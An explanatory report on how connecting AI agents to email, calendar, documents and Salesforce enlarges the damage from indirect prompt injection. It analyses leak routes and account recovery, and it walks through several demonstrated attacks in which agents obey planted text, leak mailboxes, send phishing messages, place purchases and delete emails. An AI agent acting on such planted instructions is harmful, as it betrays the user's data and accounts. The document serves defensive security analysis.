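# Connected-account risk in AI agents: how access to Gmail, Docs, Calendar and Salesforce multiplies the impact of a single trigger

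## How an AI agent comes to act in several accounts at once

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, such as searching a mailbox or booking a room. To do office work, it needs access to the user's work accounts, and by 2026 the large AI companies offered such access for email, calendars, documents and customer databases. A connected account is one in which an agent can read or act on the user's behalf. Connecting several accounts to one agent creates a security problem, because anyone who manages to steer the agent may be able to use them all.

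An agent can use several accounts to carry out a single request. If a saleswoman asks her agent to prepare her for tomorrow's customer meeting, it can look up the time and guests in Google Calendar, search Gmail for the last exchange with them, open the proposal in Google Docs, and check Salesforce, the customer database where her company records its deals. Vendors sell much the same thing. Salesforce (2026) lists meeting preparation among the 37 ready-made sales skills in its plugin for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Anthropic's product page *Claude in Chrome* describes Claude matching the people in a calendar to Salesforce contacts and drafting a record of each call.

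An AI agent can enter several accounts through connectors, which someone sets up in advance for each service, or through a browser in which the user is already signed in. The risks differ considerably between the two.

### Connectors and the OAuth grant

A connector is a link between an agent and a service. The user authorises it through OAuth, a protocol for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password, and the agent then works through the service's programming interface (API), the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs. Google sets out the sequence for its own services, and for a Gmail connector it runs like this:

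1. The agent's maker registers the program with Google and receives a client ID and usually a client secret, which identify the program from then on.
2. When the user chooses to connect Gmail, the program sends her browser to a Google address, along with a list of scopes. An OAuth scope is a named permission, such as reading mail but not sending it.
3. She signs in at Google and sees a consent screen with the permissions that the program wants. She can agree or refuse.
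4. If she agrees, Google returns a code, which the program exchanges for an access token and a refresh token. A token is a credential that lets its holder use a service within given scopes, without the password.
5. The program attaches the access token to every call it makes. Google accepts the token only for the operations and data in its scopes, so a token for Calendar does not open Contacts.
6. The access token expires after a limited time, and the program uses the refresh token to get a new one.

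A refresh token lets an agent keep using a connection months after the user made it, even when she is not at the keyboard. She can withdraw her consent at any time, according to Google's *How user authorization works*, but she has to remember that she gave it. A single access token can also carry scopes for several Google services, so the number of tokens does not reliably show how many accounts are at risk.

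Connectors used to be mostly for reading. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, said that Claude could not create or modify emails or events. The current page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, says Claude can send, reply to and forward mail, delete calendar events, manage guest lists, and share or trash files in Drive. Claude asks for approval before each email by default, but on company plans the account's owners can let members turn off this approval request.

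That approval and the OAuth scope are separate locks, and different companies hold them. Google's consent screen mentions permission to send email, as Anthropic points out, so a user who only wants her mail searched meets the sending permission anyway. Google enforces the scope. Anthropic's software asks the question. A thief who used the token from some other program would face the scope and never see the question. (How narrow a service lets its scopes be is a matter of its own.)

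In companies, the person whose data is at stake may not see a consent screen. Salesforce advertises that an administrator connects its Claude plugin once and every seller has access from the first day, without individual setup. The plugin also routes the agent's actions through Salesforce so that the company's business rules still apply. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that the connector for Microsoft's mail and files gained the ability to send email and change documents in July. An administrator must first consent to the wider permissions and switch them on.

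### Inherited sessions

A browser agent skips all six steps. When a person signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small identifying record that the browser sends back with each later request, and the site treats those requests as hers. If an agent operates the same browser, the site treats the agent's requests as hers too. The access a browser agent has because the user is already signed in is called an inherited session.

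Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's extension for the Chrome browser, reads the page, clicks, types and fills in forms "using your existing logins", according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. This is useful because the extension can also reach internal dashboards and old supplier portals that have no connector.

No scope limits the agent here, so if the saleswoman can export the whole customer list from Salesforce, the agent can too. *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis by security researchers at Zenity Labs, notes that a website cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's. Anthropic does provide some limits. Users can allow or refuse individual websites, administrators can restrict the extension to a list of approved ones, and Anthropic blocks a few categories of site outright. But none of these limits is like a permission to read mail without sending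 it, and neither Gmail nor Salesforce enforces them.

The Claude in Chrome extension acts through the user's signed-in browser, not through an OAuth grant. The permissions in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* let it read text on pages, click, type, take screenshots and start tasks at set times, but none of them is a permission on a Gmail or Salesforce account. The two kinds of access are easy to confuse because the user signs in to the extension with her Claude account, accepts permissions in Chrome, and sees Claude in Chrome listed under "Connectors" in the desktop app. Disconnecting the Gmail connector in her Google settings does not affect the extension, which can still open her mail in any browser where she remains signed in.

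The separation is also incomplete in the other direction. Zenity Labs found that the extension includes a tool for developers that lists a tab's network requests, and warned that it could expose OAuth tokens and session identifiers to the model. The tool leaves out headers and message bodies, so the risk presumably comes from tokens in the web address itself. Google advises developers against putting tokens there because addresses end up in logs.

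Anthropic's safety advice is hard to reconcile with its marketing. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension to access work accounts with sensitive company data, but the product page lists logging sales calls in Salesforce as one of its uses. A Salesforce account with active deals surely contains such data.

### Both routes in one session

Until the summer of 2026, the two routes were separate by default, because the extension's side panel ran its own sessions and the connectors belonged to the Claude apps. In August Anthropic turned the side panel into a session of Claude Cowork, its product for longer office tasks, starting with Max and Team subscribers. Anthropic says the user's connectors now work in the browser. It has since begun folding Cowork into ordinary Claude conversations on its Pro and Max plans, but the two remain separate for organisations,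 according to Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*.

A single request can now use both connectors and the browser. A saleswoman's agent might read Calendar, Gmail and Docs through connectors, then read Salesforce in a browser tab she left open because her company never approved a Salesforce connector. To keep the agent out of Salesforce, an administrator who refused the connector must also block the site in the browser extension. Live editing of Google Docs requires both routes. According to Anthropic, the connector changes the file, while the pane that displays it needs its own signed-in Google session.

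Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, from August 2026, describes a browser inside the company's desktop app that gives the agent less inherited access because it starts without the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords. Users can import their logins site by site, and the import leaves out email, banking and single sign-on sites (where one login opens many services) unless they include them. People who already use the Chrome extension have the most to separate, but the extension stays their default, so they have to change a setting to use the new browser.

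### ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot

OpenAI's ChatGPT could handle the same customer meeting. OpenAI calls connectors "apps" and "plugins". ChatGPT Work, its counterpart to Cowork, also has a browser, and its plugin directory includes Gmail, Google Drive and Salesforce. According to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, the Gmail plugin finds messages and drafts replies, and the Calendar plugin creates events. OpenAI's *Connect your favorite business tools to ChatGPT* describes a Salesforce plugin that reviews the customer records the user has permission to see and prepares follow-up.

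Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* reported that since 28 August 2026 a single ChatGPT conversation can draw on several Google accounts, such as a private and a work inbox. It also reported that the permission OpenAI requests for Gmail and Calendar goes well beyond reading. OpenAI had scheduled Atlas, its separate browser, to stop working on 9 August, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs Atlas users to the desktop app and a Chrome extension.

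Google and Microsoft already host the mail and documents that their assistants, Gemini and Copilot, work on. Google also now runs a server for each Workspace product. Through these servers, other companies' agents, including Claude, can search email, create drafts, upload files and schedule meetings. Google states that these agents have the same permissions as the user.

### Triggers and planted instructions

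A trigger is the single event that starts an agent acting, such as the saleswoman's typed request or a schedule that runs the same preparation at six every evening. Claude in Chrome lets users save a prompt as a shortcut and run it by name or on a timer. Such a shortcut is a prewritten workflow, a task whose instructions are fixed in advance. For example, she could save "prepare my next meeting" and start it with a click. An agent's reach, which security writers also call the blast radius, is everything it can read or change once triggered. Here the reach is her mailbox, calendar, documents and customer records, even if the meeting requires little of them.

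Outsiders can supply a trigger too. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. For example, an email that appears to come from a customer contains invisible text telling the agent to forward the whole thread to another address, and the agent does so while preparing the notes. The attacker needs an entry point, which is a place in a connected account where an outsider can put text that the agent will read, such as the description field of a calendar invitation. To steal data, the attacker also needs an exit route, which is an action that can send data out of the accounts, such as sending mail, sharing a file or inviting a guest.

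Security writers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, an older term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The outsider cannot open the saleswoman's Drive, but her agent can, so he writes to the agent and it shares the price file with him. Nobody steals a password, and every action in Drive comes from an authorised program.

### Why the model mixes up instructions and content

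A language model receives one sequence of text and produces what should come next. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any email the agent has just fetched. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes Claude calling a tool to open an email and receiving the text as a tool result. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has only learned to take these markers into account, and no separate mechanism stops it from acting on the text between them. A well-built database program, by contrast, receives commands and customer names through separate channels, so it doesn't execute a name that looks like a command.

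Ignoring all instructions in emails would not solve this, because users want some of them followed. If the customer writes "please bring the revised price list", the agent should find the price list as part of its preparation. An attacker's sentence can have the same form. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists "Completing instructions from emails or web content" among Claude's prohibited actions, but the model still has to judge whether each sentence is an order to refuse or information to use.

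That judgement can fail badly. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (August 2025) describes a test in which an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and added that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted them. With new defences in place, it recognised the same message as phishing. Models now refuse most of the attacks their makers try on them, so Zenity Labs overstates the problem when it writes of AI's "inability to distinguish between data and instructions". But models refuse attacks by learned judgement, and their training may not cover a new one.

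### Approval modes

An approval mode is the setting that decides whether a person, a classifier or nobody checks an action before the agent takes it. (A classifier is a model that sorts things into categories, here safe and unsafe actions.) Claude in Chrome has three:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action, so the saleswoman clicks Allow before it sends her reply to the customer.
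- In "Automatically approve", a classifier checks each action, so Claude fills in the call record without interrupting her but should stop at forwarding the thread to a stranger.
- In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks, so Claude may send the internal notes to every guest on the invitation and she learns of it afterwards.

In older accounts, the first mode is called "Ask before acting" and the last is called "Act without asking". The Cowork side panel starts in the automatic mode. Anthropic tells users to choose "Skip all approvals" only if they trust every connector, file and app in the task, so the mode evidently covers connectors as well as web pages.

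The automatic check is a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request. In Anthropic's own tests, few or no attacks got past it and the other safeguards combined. It should work best when the request is narrow. A broad request such as "Prepare me for the meeting" could justify reading almost anything about the customer, so there is less basis for flagging an action.

Some actions have their own rules in every mode. For example, granting authorisations always requires the user's explicit permission. The documents are inconsistent about purchases. Anthropic prohibits them altogether in the permissions guide but wrote in the August announcement that Claude asks first. A company that depends on the answer should find out which is correct before it connects anything that can be used to spend money.

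People tire of approving actions manually, and Zenity Labs expected users to drift towards the permissive setting for that reason. It also found a gap in the older side panel, where the user approved a plan at the start instead of each action. The researchers asked Claude to summarise a page and approved a plan to do just that, but Claude then went on to Wikipedia, which the plan had not mentioned. The Cowork panel has dropped the plan. In manual mode, the user approves each action in turn or clicks a button to allow everything on the current website.

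## Why joining accounts multiplies the damage from one trigger

Joining accounts multiplies the damage if one agent with four accounts is worse than four agents with one account each. This is a stronger claim than saying that damage adds up, which means only that an attacker can take more by steering an agent with four accounts than by steering an agent with one. The stronger claim is mostly right, but it depends on how the attacker gets in, and in one case joining the accounts makes no difference.

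### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes three conditions that must all hold for an attacker to steal data through an agent. The agent must have access to private data, read untrusted content, and be able to communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model. In the saleswoman's case, her price file is the private data, a stranger's invitation is the untrusted content, and her agent can communicate by sending mail.

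A single tool can have all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The connector could read issues filed by strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes. According to Willison, when researchers report such a flaw in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data could leave. But a user who combines tools from several makers can create the trifecta herself, and no vendor can then fix it for her.

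*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied this assembled version in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In its worked example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains planted instructions, so the agent reads a settings file with access keys from her computer and emails it to the attacker. Only the agent connects the tool that fetches posts, which can't open her files, to the tool that opens files, which can't send anything.

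Zhao and colleagues then searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and found 1,062 (8.7%) that an attacker could use in such a chain. That share is small, but it includes mail and file tools, which offices connect first.

### What each account contributes

Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Salesforce can each supply all three parts, though not equally well. The last column of the table shows the share of successful attacks on office agents in which each kind of connector was involved. These figures come from *The Enterprise's Quiet Failure Mode*, a report by the AI security vendor Straiker on attacks it ran itself.

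| Account | Entry points | Private data | Exit routes | Share of successful attacks (Straiker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Any incoming message or attachment | Correspondence, password resets, sign-in codes | Sending, replying, forwarding | 68.8% |
| Google Calendar | Title and description of an invitation | Meetings, guests, call links | Inviting a guest, editing an event that outsiders can see | 4.7% |
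| Google Docs, with the files in Drive | Shared files, comments | Proposals, price lists, contracts | Sharing a file, writing in a document that outsiders can open | 14.1% for documents, 56.2% for shared drives |
| Salesforce | Enquiry forms on the company's website, customer emails copied into a record | Customer list, deals, call notes | Emailing a contact, if the agent's permissions allow it | Not listed |

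The percentages add up to more than 100 because one attack can use several connectors. Email and shared drives total 125%, so at least a quarter of the successful attacks must have involved both. According to Straiker, the planted text usually arrives by email, the drive holds the data the attacker wants, and the attacker sends that data out by email. Attackers used calendars mostly for reconnaissance.

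These figures are shares of successful attacks, so they don't show how often attacks fail. They also depend on which connectors Straiker chose to test, and the company has an interest in alarming its customers. But the mailbox and the drive play the different roles one would expect from the table.

### Counting the routes

A leak needs an entry point, a data store and an exit route. If an agent has E entry points, D data stores and X exit routes, and can combine them freely, the number of routes from planted text to leaked data is

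E × D × X

If each account has one entry point for a trigger, one source of data and one way to send data out, an agent with one account has 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 route. Four separate agents have four routes in total, while one agent with all four accounts has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Four of those 64 stay inside a single account. The other 60 cross between accounts and exist only when one agent holds them all, such as the route from a calendar invitation to the price file in Drive to an outgoing email.

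A leak needs only three roles, so the number of ways to fill them grows with the cube of the number of connected accounts, from 1 with one account to 8 with two, 27 with three, 64 with four and 1,000 with ten. *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a paper on malicious MCP servers, claims that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface". The number of possible combinations of servers does double with each one added, but by the count above, "exponentially" is an exaggeration.

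The count of 64 routes measures how much a defender has to consider. It also shows where a restriction is useful, since closing one of the four exits removes 16 routes at once. It does not mean that an attack is 64 times as likely or does 64 times the damage, because an attacker needs only one route, and all of them run through the same model, which may refuse.

Harmful changes need a separate count because the attacker doesn't have to extract data. The attacker needs an entry point and an account the agent can write to, so the number of routes is entry points × writable accounts. Four separate agents with one account each have four routes in total, while one agent connected to all four accounts has 4 × 4 = 16. An instruction in a shared document could make the agent delete mail, cancel a meeting or mark a live Salesforce deal as lost, even if every way of sending data out were blocked.

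### An expected-loss example with assumed numbers

Suppose the saleswoman's company loses V for each of her four accounts if an attacker gets everything in it. Suppose also that each account has a 1% chance per year of delivering a successful trigger, that these chances are independent, and that after a successful trigger the company loses V for every account the agent can reach.

With four separate agents, each account is lost with probability 0.01, so the expected loss is 4 × 0.01 × V = 0.04V.

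With one joined agent, a successful trigger in any of the accounts is enough to lose them all. The chance that all four accounts get through the year without one is 0.99^4, or about 0.961. The chance of at least one is therefore about 0.039, and the expected loss is

(1 − 0.99^4) × 4V ≈ 0.158V

That is 3.94 times the loss with separate agents. The chance of at least one incident is 3.9% in both arrangements, but the loss when one occurs is usually V with separate agents and always 4V with a joined one. The ratio is slightly below four because a second successful trigger adds no further loss when the accounts are joined.

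The assumption that the agents fail independently is weak. Four separate agents may well run on the same model, and then a text that works on one may work on the others. In the extreme case, a single payload (the planted text) has a 1% chance of working, and it works on either every agent or none. If the attacker can plant it in all four accounts, the company loses everything with probability 0.01, so its expected loss is 0.04V whether the agents are separate or joined.

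But if the attacker can plant the same payload only in the mailbox, separate agents limit the loss to the mail, while one agent connected to all the accounts puts the others at risk too.

| Assumption | Four separate agents | One joined agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances of 1% | 0.04V | 0.158V | 3.94 |
| One payload works everywhere, planted in all four accounts | 0.04V | 0.04V | 1 |
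| One payload works everywhere, planted in the mailbox only | 0.01V | 0.04V | 4 |
| Independent chances of 50% | 2V | 3.75V | 1.9 |

The last row shows that separation also helps less when attacks succeed often, because the separate agents mostly fall anyway.

There is some evidence that attacks carry over from one agent to another. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) disguised their instructions as the repair of a mailbox fault and hijacked all 63 email applications they tested, needing fewer than two attempts on average for the first success. Their software wrote new text for each target, so the evidence is for a transferable technique rather than a fixed payload. All the targets were email agents, so it is unclear whether the technique would work from a calendar or a customer record.

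Their attacker needed only the victim's email address. Planting text in her shared documents or her company's customer database usually takes more effort, so an ordinary attack probably looks more like the third row than the second. In that case the multiplier is close to the number of accounts.

The example probably overstates the joined agent's risk by assuming that a successful trigger leads to the loss of everything, since a real attacker might take one file and leave. It also unrealistically gives each account the same value, though a customer list is probably worth far more than a calendar. But the example understates the risk by counting only the four connected accounts, because access to a mailbox can give an attacker access to others.

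### Email opens accounts that nobody connected

Most websites let a user reset a forgotten password through a link or code sent to her email address. Anyone who can read her email can therefore get into many accounts that she never connected to the agent, such as her shopping, travel and social media accounts. Connecting her mailbox gives the agent indirect reach into those accounts.

In *Email as a Master Key* (2018), Li, Wang and Sun studied account recovery at 239 of the web's busiest sites. Email alone was enough to reset the password on 89.1% of them. Resetting a password doesn't always get an attacker in, because he may not know the username or the site may block an unusual login, but on 81.1% of the sites access to the mailbox was all he needed. Li and colleagues could examine only six financial sites, but none of those let a user recover an account through email alone.

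Those figures are old, and many sites have since added two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. But access to the user's email can still be enough to get in. *The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter) cites a later test in which researchers locked themselves out of 71 accounts with this protection and recovered 52.1% of them using only the registered email address. A site that emails its sign-in codes in effect relies on the mail provider for its security. Users tend not to notice how much depends on one account, according to *SoK* (2024), a review of research on web authentication.

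An agent lets an attacker use a mailbox without breaking into it. The attacker requests a password reset at a shop, and planted text leads the agent to forward the reset email. In an example from Willison, the agent also deletes the reset emails, so the user sees nothing odd in her inbox. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that Zenity Labs demonstrated takeovers of Slack and X accounts using codes that an agent read from Gmail.

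An agent that can read Gmail but not send mail can still leak a code from the mailbox if it also has access to Calendar or Docs. It can put the code in the description of a calendar invitation or in a shared document.

Joining also puts these outside accounts at greater risk. If they are worth W in total, the expected loss with four separate agents is 0.01W on the assumptions above, because only the agent that reads mail can expose them. With a joined agent, a trigger in any of the four accounts can reach the mailbox, so the expected loss rises to about 0.039W. For example, a calendar invitation could now expose the saleswoman's airline account, which it couldn't do when her calendar agent was separate.

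Browser agents can also reach accounts that nobody connected in other ways. Li and colleagues found that 67 of their 239 sites accepted a Google login, so an agent in a browser signed in to Google could presumably enter some of them without a reset. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how text planted in a page makes browser agents authorise access that the user never mentioned in the task.

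### Gmail alone, and accounts with no exit

Connecting only Gmail and declining the other three connectors does not make a user safe, because Gmail alone already has the whole trifecta. The attacks in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* were all on agents that handled mail. The fake mailbox fault worked in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%), while older attacks that used open instructions to disobey the user worked in only 4.58% to 8.13%.

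But the damage in those tests was limited to what the agent could do with mail, as Wu and colleagues point out. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an assistant that handles a company's email and can also query its customer database. One planted email leads the assistant to extract the customer list and mail it to the attacker. The malicious instructions arrive by email and the data leaves the same way, so this attack works even if the database has no entry point or exit of its own.

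For someone who has already connected Gmail, connecting another account makes its data reachable through a route that already works. If the new account offers only data, the count goes from 1 × 1 × 1 to 1 × 2 × 1, which adds one route. Many people connect their mail first, and for them this describes the increase better than the leap from 1 to 64, which comes from accounts that also add entry points and exits.

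An account with no exit can still add many leak routes to a joined agent, because it can use the other accounts' exits. On its own, it has no leak routes, since the number of routes is entry points times data sources times exits, and it has zero exits. Three full accounts joined together have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes. Adding a fourth account with an entry point and data but no exit raises the total to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. If the fourth account also had an exit, the total would be 64, so 21 of the 37 added routes exist even without that exit.

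The objection holds only if the agent has no way to send data out, which is hard to arrange. Willison counts any web request as a possible way out, even one that only loads an image, as well as any link the user might click. The agent's chat window can show images and links, so it may leak data even if none of the connected accounts can send anything. A company that relies on the agent being unable to send data out has to check the whole agent, including its chat window.

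### What happens to the walls between browser tabs

Web browsers have long used the same-origin policy to keep sites apart. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a page's address, and a script on a page from one origin cannot read a page from another. If the saleswoman has Salesforce open in one tab and a malicious site in the next, the malicious site's scripts cannot read her customer records. She can still copy a name from one tab to the other herself, because the policy restricts only scripts.

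A browser agent can do the same by reading a page in one tab, keeping the text in its working history and typing it into another tab. The browser doesn't block this because no script crosses between the sites.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browser agents in early 2026 and found that they differed widely in what they were allowed to see. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read content from other sites when a page displayed it in an embedded frame. Most agents that could read several tabs needed the user's permission first. Copilot in Microsoft Edge read them without needing permission, but it could not type into pages, so an attacker has no obvious way to get the data out.

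Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a cross-site theft only in Atlas. Their simple planted instruction failed on Claude, Gemini and Comet because the models refused it. But the separation between sites in these browsers now depends on the model's refusal instead of a fixed rule. The same-origin policy still stops ordinary scripts, and the agent in Firefox received only the text of a page that the user had asked it to summarise, without embedded frames. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) therefore overstated the problem when it called the policy "irrelevant" once an assistant acts with the user's privileges, and Brave makes a competing browser.

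Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often the separation fails under attack. In their main tests, an agent first did a harmless task on a page with private information, such as an inbox, calendar or document, then went to a page on another site that contained a planted request for that information. They combined ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination and counted a run as a failure only if the exact data requested appeared on the second page.

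BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, put data from email, calendar and document pages into the attacker's Google Form in every run. On imitation Reddit pages, it leaked email data in 28% of runs, calendar data in 26% and document data in 20%. Those rates rose to 68%, 73% and 45% after Wang and colleagues had another model improve the planted text. Forms probably drew more leaks because their owner controls the whole page and because agents expect to fill in a form. Comet, which had resisted Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instruction, put private data into forms in 87 of 90 runs across three models.

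The tests favoured the attacker in some ways. Most of the pages were imitations, the agent had just handled the private data, and the planted text asked for exactly that data. When Wang and colleagues removed the planted text and let the agent visit the two pages in turn, no data passed between them. Even without an attacker, the agent leaked data every time one page displayed the other in an embedded frame and the user asked for a written summary of everything on it.

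Signed-in tabs can let an attacker change a user's accounts as well as leak data from them. Browser makers and websites spent years defending against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes the browser send a command to another site where the user is signed in. An agent that obeys planted text can bring the problem back by opening the other site and filling in a form there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner thought this was especially dangerous in Claude in Chrome because it could run its own scripts in any page or frame, although they found no planted instruction that made it do so.

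The earlier formulas used four accounts because the saleswoman had connected four. For a browser agent, the number is closer to the number of sites where she is signed in, minus any that she or her company has blocked, and she never chose those accounts one by one. If there are twenty such sites and each can play every role, there are 8,000 routes for a leak and 400 for a harmful change. The true figures are lower because outsiders cannot plant text on every site.

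## Planted instructions in emails, invitations, documents and sales leads

In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs showed how an attacker could use one planted email to exploit a browser signed in to many sites. The victim asked Claude in Chrome to summarise her latest emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. She received the summary, but the attacker obtained her mail and files and could sign in to her Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts.

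Security companies staged this attack and the ones that follow as laboratory demonstrations, and none of the companies reports a real victim. The demonstrations show which routes an agent has followed through a set of accounts, but not how often criminals try them. Vendors have since fixed several of the flaws, including all four of the older ones described below.

### One email to Claude in Chrome

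Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome: From alert(1) to Full Account Takeover* describes an email that looked like an invitation to coffee from someone called John. Claude, not the victim, opened the email to write a summary, treated its hidden text as a request from her, and ran a script in the page.

A script running in a page where the user is signed in can act as that user. Claude refused openly harmful code, so the researchers hid theirs behind a task that looked trivial. Once the code was running, it could copy the mailbox without any further decision by Claude. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no planted instruction that made Claude run a script, but Zenity had already found one.

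The researchers used it against five accounts:

| Account | How the attack got in | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | The victim was signed in | Emails from the inbox, sent to the attacker's server |
| Google Drive | The victim was signed in | Editing rights to every file |
| Slack | A sign-in code sent to her Gmail | Her message history and her identity |
| X | A password-reset code sent to her Gmail | A signed-in session |
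| Claude.ai | A login link sent to her Gmail | Past chats, uploaded files and her connectors |

The victim had not asked Claude to do anything in Slack or X. The attacker got into both through her mailbox, which shows the danger of email-based account recovery. For Slack, the attacker used a second copy of Claude in Chrome to request the sign-in code, while the script in the victim's browser waited for it to arrive.

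If the attack shares a Drive file with the attacker's own Google account, he could still open it after the victim changes her password and signs out everywhere. To remove his access, she has to find the shared file and stop sharing it with him.

For someone with several connected accounts, the Claude.ai account is the most serious one to lose. An attacker signed in as the victim can use the connectors she authorised, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. If her company had also connected Salesforce, he could presumably use his own computer to ask Claude for the customer list. He would no longer need planted text, because he could type the instructions himself, and any request for approval would appear on his screen.

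According to Zenity, approval prompts did not reliably stop the attack, because a user could approve a reasonable-looking task without seeing what it would allow.

Zenity reported the planted script to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 and the account takeovers on 12 January 2026. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. When Zenity published its findings in August, it wrote that the weaknesses remained, and SecurityWeek also described them as unpatched. Ordinary engineering could probably stop an outsider's code from loading into a signed-in page, although planted instructions in general are arguably a weakness of language models and shouldn't be handled as software bugs.

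Zenity has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security for AI agents. It announced $125 million in new funding in the week it presented the work, as CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* noted. Zenity doesn't name the Claude model it attacked, say how many attempts the chain needed, or give a success rate.

The same research, which Zenity calls PleaseFix, covered four other browser agents. In Perplexity's Comet, a calendar invitation gave the researchers access to files on the computer and to the victim's password manager. In Chrome, they made Gemini delete servers the user rented from Amazon. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported that only Google patched everything Zenity had found in its product. The other companies said they could not reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing.

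### A comment on X and ChatGPT Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser through a comment under a post on X, where any stranger can write. The user asks Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment leads Atlas to a website the attacker built and then to WhatsApp, where Atlas sends phishing messages from her account to all her contacts. After a similar request, Atlas places an Amazon order on her card, addressed to the attacker.

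These attacks did damage mainly through the agent's ability to write and buy, so a company that guarded only against stolen files would have missed them.

Atlas had several checks that judged whether a page or an action looked suspicious, and Zenity got past them all. It could not get past a fixed rule in the browser's code against clicking the final purchase button. But Atlas could still write to Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, and Rufus placed the order as if the customer had asked for it. A ban on one button is of limited use if another program on the same site will press it on request. (SC Media reported that Rufus swapped the goods for an Xbox. By Zenity's account the order was for a tablet, and Rufus merely described it wrongly.)

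Before Zenity reported any of this, OpenAI had updated Atlas with a model trained to resist planted instructions. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's findings in February 2026 but issued no patch for them. It has since retired the browser, according to a notice on its *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

### A calendar invitation that waits for a question

In January 2026, after Google had dealt with the flaw, the security company Miggo published an attack on Google's Gemini that used only the calendar. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in the description, which had no effect until the victim asked Gemini something like "Am I free on Saturday?"

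To answer, Gemini read her events, including the planted one. It then summarised her meetings for a particular day and put the summary in the description of a new event, as Android Authority explained. Gemini told her the time was free. In many companies the attacker could open the new event and read about her private meetings, according to TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026).

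The attack came in through the calendar, took data stored there and sent it out the same way. It exposed only meeting data because it used only the calendar. Calendars played little part in Straiker's successful attacks, but a calendar can leak data even when it is the only connected account.

An invitation can also give an attacker a way into other accounts. TechBriefly reports that the security company SafeBreach used invitations to make Gemini leak sensitive data in August 2025. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* lists email theft and control of smart-home devices among the results of such research. Google says it fixed that flaw too.

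Google already used a separate model to detect malicious instructions, but it missed Miggo's because they appeared harmless, requesting a summary and a new event that the user could have asked for herself. CyberInsider reported that Google confirmed the flaw and added protections.

### A shared document found by a company search

Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, could search an organisation's mail, calendars and documents together. Noma Security showed that an outsider could use this search to attack the organisation by sharing a single Google Doc, and named the attack GeminiJack. An email or a calendar invitation would also have worked.

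The employee did not have to open the document. She might search for "show me our budgets", and Gemini would retrieve the planted document along with the genuine ones, according to Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. The hidden instructions in the planted document made Gemini run another search, such as one for emails from the sales department.

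SC Media reported that Gemini put the results into the web address of an image on the attacker's server, so a request for the image delivered the data. No connected account had to send an email or share a file, so removing those permissions from the agent would not have prevented the loss, as Willison's warning about web requests implies.

The attacker had to guess what employees would search for, since an irrelevant document might never come up, but a word such as "budget" is not hard to guess. He didn't need to know where the valuable data was, because Gemini could find it for him.

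Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Google had patched the product by the time Noma published the details in December. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), classes the case as a hazard because Noma and Google dealt with it before any harm occurred.

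### Instructions that stay in memory and spread

The instructions in GeminiJack worked only when a search retrieved them. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that made planted instructions in ChatGPT run again with every message. In the simplest version, the attacker emailed the instructions to the user. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email and sent private data to the attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer could not detect the theft.

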